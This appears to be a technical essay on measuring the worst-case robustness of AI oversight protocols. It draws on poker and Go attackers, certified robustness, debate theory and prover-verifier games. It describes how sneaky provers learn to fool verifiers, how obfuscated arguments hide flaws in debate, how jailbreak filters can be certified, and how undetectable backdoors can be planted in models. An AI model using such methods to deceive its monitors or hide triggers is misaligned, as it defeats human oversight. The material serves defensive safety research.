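Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker in which the rules fix the size of every bet. It has about 9 × 10^17 states, and visiting each once would take ten years at three billion a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) avoided this by grouping the states that look the same to an onlooker who cannot see the private cards, and reusing calculations within each group. With this and other speedups, computing the exact best response to a poker program took just over a day on 72 processors.

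They applied the method to programs from a 2010 competition. The table gives each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry. Both are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
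| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

For comparison, a strong professional aims to win about 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Rockhopper ranked first although it was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO won a separate event that rewarded winning the most from the whole field, although it was the second most exploitable program here. The match results were somewhat informative, since the two programs that lost most heavily to Rockhopper were also among the three most exploitable. But GGValuta and PULPO did about equally well against Rockhopper, and their worst-case losses differ by 162.

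Computing a best response in this sense requires knowing the program's entire strategy in advance. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an adversary without that knowledge could win even the 135 available against the best program.

They also found that training against a restricted opponent can eventually make a strategy more exploitable. Designers couldn't solve the full game, so they solved a simplified one that treated similar hands as identical. As training continued, the strategy became steadily harder to beat in the simplified game, but its exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose. A team that measured exploitability only in the simplified game would have missed this rise.

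Exact measurement still helped the field. Programs from the University of Alberta became less exploitable over four years of competitions, and in 2015 researchers essentially solved limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, credit much of the progress in this form of poker to the ability to measure how far a strategy was from optimal. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact calculations for five other games, each with millions of situations that a player can tell apart. The calculations run in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Across 7,000 training runs, algorithms designed for such games did no better than simpler general-purpose ones, which researchers had long dismissed, often based on head-to-head matches. In the largest games,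 head-to-head play is still the usual measure, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A cheaper attacker for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, so it has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling built an attacker called local best response that needs less computation. After each action, it uses the program's strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then chooses the action that would win the most on average if nobody bet again. Because local best response is itself a legal strategy, its average winnings cannot exceed those of the true best response.

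Even this short-sighted attacker won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each of four competition programs, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. The top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 24 thousandths of one another. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in that competition, but the attacker won up to 4,020 thousandths per hand from Slumbot and only 3,302 from Act1.

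The attacker's results depended heavily on its settings. It won 619 per hand from the 2013 version of Hyperborean when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in all four rounds, and 5,062 when the researchers made it hold back until the last two rounds. It could also have held back under the first setting, so having more options made it perform worse. This is one of the warning signs that researchers look for when they re-test image classifiers.

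One program shows the rock-paper-scissors error at full scale. Its model of the game distinguished every possible hand but included only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Restricted to those actions, local best response lost 536 per hand, which would suggest a very safe program, while a full best response won 90. When the researchers gave local best response its 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The figure of 90 was correct for the restricted game, but opponents in the real game could make bets that the program's model left out.

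### Learned best responses

Once the tested player's strategy is fixed, that player becomes part of the attacker's environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers this way, combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The approach needs no expert knowledge of the game. However, training may stop short of the best strategy, so the attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

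In small games where the exact value could be computed, the learned attackers recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of it. In a version of no-limit poker with four actions, the learned attacker recovered 99% against a program that played at random, while local best response recovered 65%. Against a program that always called, the learned attacker recovered 69% and local best response 99%. How much an attacker misses therefore depends on the opponent, so a tester cannot measure the shortfall once and apply the same correction everywhere. Running several attackers and keeping the best result helps, as it did for image classifiers. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three best responses by different methods for this reason, and still describes the highest result as a lower bound.

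Learned attackers can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that could exploit a chess program saved early in its training, but not versions saved later. The later program was still weak, roughly level with the lowest setting of the standard chess engine Stockfish, so opponents that could beat it certainly existed. The researchers think that the attacker, which was trained from scratch, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A drop in an attacker's success is therefore hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that learned attackers' winnings against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker fell from about 1.0 to 0.25 units a round as the program trained. The program may have become less exploitable, or it may only have become harder to learn to exploit.

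Testing the attacker on weaknesses of known size can help separate these explanations. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) does this in simulated takeover auctions, mixing a near-optimal bidding strategy with random bidding to produce strategies whose exploitability can be computed exactly. A learned attacker's estimates stayed close to the true values. The same kind of attacker then found nothing to exploit in an auction too large for an exact calculation. The paper infers that exploitability there is below about 0.01, the smallest amount the test could detect, but does not call this a guarantee. The exact checks covered auctions in which bidders receive up to three private signals, and the large auction has eight. The conclusion therefore assumes that the attacker is as good with eight signals as with three, but in chess a method that worked on an easier target failed on a harder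 one.

### KataGo and its attackers

The best-known learned attacks are on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with search, and its search effort is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. Recent versions play better than any human with as few as 64 visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers by having them play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query the copy's network on any position but could not see its weights.

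Researchers trained an attacker that won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by inducing it to end the game too early. After they patched this weakness, the attacker lost all of 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the patched version. It found an unrelated weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones, now called the cyclic attack, and won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

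Both attackers lose to amateurs, so ranking candidate attackers by how well they play Go would have put these two near the bottom. KataGo's results against strong players had shown no sign of the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, no one had exploited either weakness. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

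KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against a version from May 2023. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three defences. The table gives the training effort for cases in which the attacker's was a fraction of the victim's.

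| Victim | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| KataGo, 2022, patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

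The vision transformer lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits, but the attack took a lot of computation. The attacker was a retrained version of the original cyclic attacker, whose training had already used about four times as much computation as training the transformer.

The nine-round defence shows that results against old attackers can be misleading. The final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, but lost 81% to a fresh one. In three of the nine rounds the attacker made little progress, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. But the ninth attacker also beat the programs from those rounds, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. The fresh attacker was limited too. Its win rate levelled off at 4% when the program used 4,096 visits, while the ninth attacker won 42% of games when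 the program used 65,536.

Defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their experiment finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The weakness may also have outlasted the study. Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles, said in August 2026 that the strongest Go programs can now be beaten this way even by someone who gives them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is only a player's remark, but the researcher who copied the attack in 2022 had also won while giving KataGo nine stones. Winning by playing well is much harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, according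 to 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

### Where oversight differs from a game

Go should be an easy setting in which to build a robust system, because each turn offers a limited set of legal moves, the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, and the program plays far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the progress in limit poker shows that sustained work can produce robust programs for some games. Evidence from games is therefore more useful for showing how results from a test attacker can mislead than for predicting how often oversight protocols fail.

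Computing an exact best response requires a complete list of the attacker's moves, and nobody has one for an agent that can write any text and run any program. The four-action poker program lost 90 per hand to the best opponent limited to the moves its designers had allowed for, and at least 2,403 per hand to an opponent that could make other moves. A calculation that covers only the attacks a protocol's designers have thought of could likewise underestimate the worst case.

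The payoffs in AI oversight are also uncertain. Two of the exploits in Go depended on scoring. Timbers and colleagues found one against a program other than KataGo, which lost under the computer's rules in positions where human players would have declared it the winner. KataGo lost games for a similar reason when it passed early. These losses counted because everyone had agreed on the rules, but overseers often haven't agreed on what counts as harm. A misaligned model's goals also may not be the exact opposite of its developer's. If the game is not zero-sum, the attack that best serves the model's goals may not be the most damaging one, and the two bounds on the game's value no longer apply. A protocol's worst-case risk is still well defined, because it depends on what an attacker could do, whatever its goals.

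Finally, these attackers learned from huge numbers of games against a frozen opponent that they could query freely. Testers can give an attacker similar access when the protocol is a fixed monitor model. Debate also resembles a game in having set turns and opposed payoffs, but a human judge cannot judge a million rounds or give the same verdict every time. When people do part of the checking, a test attacker will usually have far less practice than KataGo's attackers had, so its failure to find a weakness is weaker evidence that none exists.

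## Proofs that cover every attacker in a defined class

When nobody can compute the best attack, a proof may still limit how well it could do. A certified bound is a proved upper limit on failure that holds for every attacker in a defined class, including attackers that nobody has built. Call this limit U. A test attacker â from the same class supplies a lower limit, so the worst-case risk lies in a bracket:

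R(P, â) ≤ R*(P) ≤ U.

The attacker gap is then at most U − R(P, â). Image researchers report accuracy instead of risk, which reverses the direction of the bounds. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes certified accuracy as a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under attack as an upper bound. These bounds were close for the handwritten-digit classifier whose attacker gap was at most 0.64 points.

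A loose certificate makes a system look less safe than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look too safe. The certificate may therefore lead a developer to reject a good system, but it won't lead anyone to trust a bad one, as long as the proof is correct and the real attacker belongs to the class. Attacks can also reveal mistakes in the proof or the code, because accuracy should never fall below the certified figure. The 2025 paper ran AutoAttack at several attack budgets to check this, and accuracy stayed above the certified figure at each one.

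### Randomized smoothing

Exact proofs of how a neural network responds to every small change to an image have worked only for networks of moderate size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by building a "smoothed" classifier from an ordinary one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts only a little, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes cannot change.

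The proof for two classes makes this exact. Suppose that the ordinary classifier gives the right label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The attacker adds a change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels (the ℓ2 norm). Many classifiers would produce the same share p, so the proof looks for the one whose vote falls furthest. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and after the change its share of correct votes is

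Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The correct label keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where R is a distance and not a failure rate. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A change of size 0.3 leaves the correct label with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of size 0.64 could bring it down to half. For comparison, a change of size 1.0 could move one pixel across its whole brightness range, or 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

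Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p. If 90,000 of those copies get the winning label, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.641 to 0.632. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, because 100,000 samples cannot show that p is exactly 1. Sampling also leaves up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even this too high for security-critical uses and favours methods that give certainty.

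Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The certificate covers attackers who know everything about the classifier, however it was trained. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p alone. But an attacker just inside the radius can still make the vote so close that a classifier using a limited number of copies has to abstain.

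### How wide the bracket is

Accuracy on ordinary images is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged. The table uses this limit to show the greatest possible width of the bracket for classifiers built with three methods. The first two methods come from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). Both papers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The two smoothing rows describe separate classifiers from the 2019 paper, trained with different amounts of noise.

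| Method | Images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEllips (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 84.5% | 90.1% | 5.6 points |
| GenEllips (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 78.2% | 90.1% | 11.9 points |
| GenEllips (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40.5% | 90.1% | 49.6 points |
| HyCAS (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 44.3% | 85.4% | 41.1 points |
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 18 points |
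| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 32 points |

A real attack can lower the top of the bracket, but only for the classifier it attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) covers 20 classifiers built to resist changes of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which average about 92% accuracy on ordinary images and 76% under attack. GenEllips certifies 78.2% at the same radius. The certified figure can exceed the attacked one because they describe different classifiers. GenEllips also builds on an approximate model of a pretrained network's features, so its certificate deserves more scrutiny than one from smoothing, which needs no such model.

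*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both the certified accuracy of a detector of hostile network traffic and the share of attacks it resisted. These were 67.5% and 91.4% in one setting, and 70% and 100% in another. Part of the gap arises because the second figure excludes cases that the detector got wrong before any attack. The certificates also used only 200 noisy copies, which made them conservative, and the attacks were prepared against a different model, which probably made them weak. The size of the gap between the two figures is not enough to determine how much of it comes from a loose proof and how much from a poor attack.

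Reported robustness tends to rise as work on certificates improves, whereas better attacks lower it. *CTBENCH* (2024) re-ran published methods of training certifiable classifiers with well-tuned settings and a consistent certification procedure, and almost all of them did better than their designers had reported. Although certificates protect against overestimating a system's robustness, earlier comparisons between methods had been unfair because the older methods were poorly tuned. In the re-run, the newest methods' advantage over them shrank considerably.

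*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) covers predictors that give a band of likely values for each case. It derives upper and lower bounds on the probability that some change within a chosen region puts a case outside its band. The bounds are calculated from the training data alone, without noisy copies or a separate test set, but the data must be independent draws from a single distribution. They hold for every change in the region, even if designers trained the predictor against only a handful of sample changes. Testers can also enlarge the region afterwards to see how the predictor would cope with stronger attacks than its designers planned for. The guarantee applies to support vector methods and related optimisation problems, which are much simpler than the neural networks in most monitors.

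All these results depend on a region that someone has to choose. A real attacker may make a large, visible change instead of a small one. This is one reason to distinguish certified robustness from security, as the title of *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) does.

### Certificates for language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, so certificates for language models usually limit how many tokens (words or fragments of words) an attacker may add or change. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It uses a filter that recognises a harmful request P, which an attacker tries to hide by adding up to d tokens. The procedure deletes tokens in every way that could undo such an addition and runs the filter on each result. One of these deletions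 removes exactly what the attacker added and leaves P, which the filter recognises.

The computation required depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The last column of the table is for a received prompt of 100 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20.

| Attacker may add tokens | Number of checks grows with | Checks in the example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
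| In one block anywhere | n × d, where n is the prompt's length | up to 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | n to the power d | more than 5 × 10^20 |

The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, so it can be measured without a test attacker. Kumar and colleagues obtained 92% with one language model as the filter and 100% with a smaller model trained for the job. Both rates come from one collection of harmful requests and could be lower on other kinds. Erase-and-check also raises false alarms, because a single positive verdict is enough to block a prompt. When set to cover additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the first filter still passed 97% of harmless prompts.

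A variant that uses less compute checks only a random sample of the deletions. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the prompts produced by one well-known attack algorithm. This rate was measured against one test attacker, and sampling loses the guarantee for other attackers.

The certificate covers only P with a few tokens added, so it doesn't cover a reworded request. Deleting tokens from the reworded request doesn't restore P, and the procedure is certain to catch it only if the filter already flags the new wording. A larger edit budget would not solve this. Two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common, so a budget that covered every rewording would have to let the attacker replace every word. It would then cover every text of the same length, including harmless ones, and no useful filter could give them all the same label. Distance is a better guide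 to meaning for images, because two images separated by a small distance almost always show the same thing.

Later certificates take less computation but assume more about the attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If the attack fails on each altered copy with probability 0.8, it fails on at least half of ten copies with probability 99.4%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the formal certificate, which requires the attacker's added text to be "k-unstable", meaning it stops working once k of its characters change. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who finds text that survives such changes.

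*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing the altered text to keep working with a small probability, and derives its bounds partly from data. If the data come from known attacks, the guarantee extends only to new attacks that are about as fragile, so the certificate is still subject to the attacker gap. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead creates copies of the user's query with parts removed at random, while leaving the developer's instructions in place. This helps when the attacker has changed so few words that many copies omit all of them. If the attacker rewords nearly the whole query, hardly any copy will omit every changed word.

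### Soundness and repetition

Proofs about oversight itself mostly come from the theory of interactive proofs. A prover, who may be dishonest and far more capable, tries to convince a verifier with little time that a claim is true. Two properties describe such a protocol:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability greater than s, the soundness error.

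The second property covers every prover, so s is a certified bound on the protocol's failure rate for false claims. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes statistical soundness, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers whose running time stays within realistic limits. The choice between them is part of the threat model.

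Repetition makes a soundness error shrink quickly. Suppose that s = 1/3 and the verifier runs the protocol five times with fresh random choices, accepting the claim only if every round succeeds. A dishonest prover may remember earlier rounds and change strategy. But the bound covers every strategy, so the chance of passing any round is at most 1/3 whatever happened before it. The chance of passing all five is therefore at most

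(1/3)^5 = 1/243,

or about 0.4%. If an honest prover always passes a single round, the repetition does it no harm.

A failure rate measured on one attacker does not shrink in the same way. Suppose a monitor always misses 20% of a test attacker's attempts and misses each of the others with probability 1/6. Its overall miss rate is 20% + 80% × 1/6, or one third. Five independent reviews of each attempt would catch almost all of the others, but the miss rate would still be about 20%, nearly 50 times the 1/243 given by raising one third to the fifth power. Multiplication fails here because an attempt that passes the first review is more likely than average to be one the monitor always misses. An attacker who knows which attempts those are can pass all five reviews every time.

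Even without such blind spots, the one third applies only to the attacker in the test. If a better attacker passes a single review 90% of the time, it passes five independent ones 59% of the time. Multiplying the bound across rounds is valid only when it holds for every attacker in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Classical interactive proofs need a claim stated in exact mathematical terms, but overseers often want to check claims that depend on human judgement. The theory represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The main results for a single prover fail once a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by adding a second prover that argues against the first.

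In the simplest version, the first debater writes out every step of an argument, the second names a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest opponent wins by naming it. If every step is right, the first debater wins whichever step the opponent names. The soundness error is zero, and human checking does not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the debaters need only moderate computing power to play honestly and the verifier needs far less. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

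People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version works with probabilities. In the paper's example, a review of research on caffeine and learning, the first debater might state that a person would find a study clearly flawed with probability 3/4. If the second debater disputes this, the verifier asks human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The paper proves that this version has a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness error of 2/5.

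With these figures, the verifier accepts true claims only slightly more often than false ones, so repetition separates them slowly. Requiring every round to accept would reject most true claims, so the verifier must go by the majority. Five rounds reduce the soundness error from 40% to about 32%, and 101 rounds reduce it to about 2%.

The theorem for the second version also assumes that small errors in human judgement cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. If every probability in the human answers shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final verdict must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the argument. But even when K is 1, a disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgement with the constants in the published protocol, because the verifier must detect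 errors as small as 1/600. A version that the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

Two more assumptions are that honest debaters can predict human answers very accurately and that people could check the whole argument if they had the time. The protocol allows for random variation in human answers, but not for questions that people consistently get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both imperfect predictions and fallible judges as open problems.

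### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step can take a great deal of work, so earlier designs let the debaters break a claim into parts and pursue only the disputed part. This recursion lets a dishonest debater hide an error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can show with a fast test that x is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But finding out which one requires factoring x, and no published method can do that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

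Both debaters know that the argument is flawed, but neither knows where the error is. The honest debater loses because it cannot point to the flaw. This problem first appeared in practical experiments with debate.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks the claim into parts, and her opponent, the estimator Bob, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a part for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that part, and at the last level a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she has its direction right. If one of 100 parts is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Alice can only guess which part to choose, and Bob's estimate for a true part is wrong by only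 one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

This protects against obfuscation but also makes honest arguments harder to defend, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. The theorem therefore requires an honest argument to be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most ρ times that chance. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the supporting studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. Honest provers must also know the answer to every part of their own argument. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, so the stability assumption affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety.

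The safety guarantee covers the average over a stated distribution of questions, not each question. If training succeeds, the theorem may guarantee correct answers to 95% of questions, but the other 5% could include the ones that matter most. A worst-case claim would need a separate argument that an attacker cannot choose the question. The amount of computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, q. The formula contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion for ten.

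An earlier version of the published theorem was also wrong. It defined stability through conditional probabilities, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. A certified bound depends on its proof being correct, which is a reason to have a computer check the proof.

### Where imperfect training breaks the link

A debate theorem covers every dishonest debater but assumes that the honest one plays correctly. In practice, developers would train both. Suppose the trained honest debater fails to find the wrong step in 10% of flawed arguments. The simplest debate protocol then accepts those arguments, although its theoretical soundness error is zero. An attacker who learns which flaws the honest debater overlooks can succeed more often than the measured 10%, and repeating the debate won't help.

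Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee for the honest side. In the 2023 protocol, one honest strategy works against every opponent. The 2025 theorem guarantees only that for each Alice there is a suitable Bob, so a Bob that developers have trained and then frozen has no guarantee against a new Alice. The proof constructs Bob through a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run it. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but developers would still have to find him through training.

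The training would have to be extremely accurate. The paper's result on correct answers assumes that Alice and Bob have each come within a small margin of their best possible payoff, given how the other responds. For 95% correct answers, ρ = 4 and a debate with depth five, the formula puts this margin at

0.01 / 4^6 ≈ 0.0000024,

on a scale where the reward in the final round can reach 1. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning in poker and chess have missed their best responses by far more than that. The theorem also lets developers judge success from Alice's average payoff, but only when Bob has trained well enough. A poorly trained Bob lets a dishonest Alice collect a high payoff too, and the developers could mistake this for success.

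Chen and colleagues question debate's assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They return to a single prover, so they don't need an honest opponent. No such protocol can work for every computation that consults an oracle, so they restrict the problem. In their main case, the conclusion must stay the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. A prover who falsifies 1% of the answers has about a 0.7% chance of escaping 500 random checks, and one who falsifies fewer cannot change the conclusion. The full protocol must also prove that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. The protocol gives a bound that holds for all provers, but only on tasks that people can describe as a precise computation with enough redundancy in its human judgements.

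### Training a checker against a prover that misleads

Prover–verifier training is meant to make a verifier sound through practice. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. A small verifier model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model then trained to convince the verifier, earning rewards for doing so with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in a "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier trained on solutions that included those of the earlier provers.

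The researchers tested each verifier against separately trained sneaky provers that used three reward schemes. The provers needed more and more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, none of the three could fool a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 training steps. Two of them could still fool a verifier a tenth of that size until round four. The sneaky solutions also became subtler, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

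A theorem in the paper links the ideal outcome of this game to perfect completeness and soundness, but it assumes a prover that can produce any solution. It does not guarantee that training will reach that outcome. Kirchner and colleagues therefore settled for a relaxed form of soundness, which requires a low error rate against attacks found with limited effort. They describe their test attacks as "far from complete" and know of no simple way to establish robustness against every sneaky prover of the same kind. The 8,000 steps are a budget for a test attacker, so withstanding that attacker gives a verifier a measured risk, not a certified bound.

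### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography also sets limits on what any test can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the decision they want by altering a few details of an application. The model behaves normally for everyone else.

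The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The altered application contains a hidden signature, and the model changes its decision only when the signature is valid. A tester who can query the model but not inspect it would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can do this.

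For such a model, the attacker gap can reach its maximum. An attacker with the key always succeeds, while a test attacker without it gets the same results as on a clean model, however long it runs. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, defenders can rely on a secret that they can replace, but here the attacker holds the secret and the defender may not know it exists.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from testers who can read the whole model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple learning methods, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, but not for modern language models.

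This second kind of backdoor would also limit what certificates can do. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone could alter it to produce classifiers with an undetectable backdoor. If a fast certifier approved the robust classifiers and refused the backdoored ones, it could be used to detect the backdoor. Any fast certifier must therefore approve some backdoored classifiers or refuse nearly all of the robust ones.

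Randomized smoothing avoids this obstacle because it changes the classifier instead of certifying the one the company delivered. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse it as a remedy, since adding noise can mask the hidden signal. This remedy works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations can be. A company that expects the noise can design a backdoor that needs larger alterations, and enough noise to stop those may make the model useless. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either, since the signature-based kind can survive it. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company followed the procedure, but this is much harder when the bank is also paying the company to design the procedure.

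The results apply to a trainer who deliberately plants a backdoor with cryptographic tools. Attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data have less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates their backdoors from the cryptographic kind. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence that a model has no backdoor when the developers trained it themselves and mainly worry about contaminated data than when someone they do not trust trained it.

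## What a run of failed attacks shows

Most oversight protocols have no proof of safety and no computable best attack, so the evidence that they are safe is often a list of failed attacks. If a test attacker makes n attempts and none succeeds, the measured failure rate is zero. The true rate against that attacker may still be higher, but statistics can give an upper bound on it.

### The rule of three

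If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

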